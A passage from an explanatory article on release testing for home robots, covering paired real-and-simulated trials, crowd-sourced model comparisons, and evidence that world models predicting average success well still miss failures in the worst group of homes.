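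Another way to spread the work is to involve more testers. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), researchers at seven universities ran 612 comparisons between pairs of control models. They chose their own tasks and scenes, and didn't know which model was which. A similar network could reach many more homes than one company's staff. But these comparisons produce a ranking, and the best of seven models may still have a success rate below 90%. For a release test, the testers would need to count successes, in homes chosen by someone else.

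### Replacing real runs with simulated ones

Simulated runs are easy to produce but biased. Badithela and colleagues correct the bias by running some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulator. They average a large number of simulated runs and add the average difference, real minus simulated, from the paired trials. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both averages.

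They tested this with a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For one control model, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a second model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

The second model's results came from four starting positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in the simulator. Without the hard position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but it could not predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones.

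Much of what a simulator gets right may be the difference between kinds of home, such as narrow hallways being harder than wide ones. Those differences don't help within a group of similar homes, so a saving measured across all homes could shrink or disappear in the separate tests that the eight-group rule requires. The maker would need paired runs in every group to find out.

### Do good average predictions find the worst group?

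Building a simulator for each home takes work, so researchers increasingly use world models, which are AI models that generate video of what would happen after each of the robot's actions. Some predict average success well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on six control models, each with 90 sessions on real robots. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

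That test was easier than a release test. The world model received each session's starting image and action sequence, so it did not have to predict how the robot would react to its own mistakes. If those actions came from the real runs, the test also did not reduce the number of real runs needed.

A world model's errors on different groups of homes can cancel in an average. Suppose the robot succeeds 97% of the time in seven groups and 76% in the eighth, for an average of 94.4%. A world model that predicted 94.4% for every group would get the average right but overestimate the success rate in the worst group by 18 points.

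*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors of this kind. It ran the same robot control models in a conventional simulator, which served as the reference, and in seven world models that generated the robot's view as it acted. The world model that best tracked success rates across five control models had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference. For the stage of the task at which each control model failed, its correlation was only 0.052. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the difference.

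The researchers also selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size sharply changed the reference success rate. The seven world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the reference success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

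Since Zhang and colleagues chose scenes with sharp changes, these figures don't describe world models' accuracy in general. But a worst-group test is meant to find such changes. A model that smooths them out will make a robot's success look more even across homes than it is, and will usually predict too high a success rate for the worst group.

Training data probably explain part of this. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and Tu and colleagues found that six earlier world models reproduced failed runs less accurately than successful ones. They narrowed the difference in their own model by training it further on altered actions that tend to cause failures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the models it used for comparison often overestimated success. The problem is worse for rare hazards because real-world data on them are incomplete, as *Towards Safe World Models*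 (2026) points out, so there is little to train a model on or check it against.

Good average predictions are therefore not evidence of good worst-group predictions, and a maker should not use today's world models to justify skipping real tests for any group. It can still use them to decide where to test first. If a world model predicts failures in dim rooms with low tables, a few runs there may be enough to end a test that the robot would have failed anyway. The robot still has to complete its 402 runs in every group, even if the model predicts no failures.
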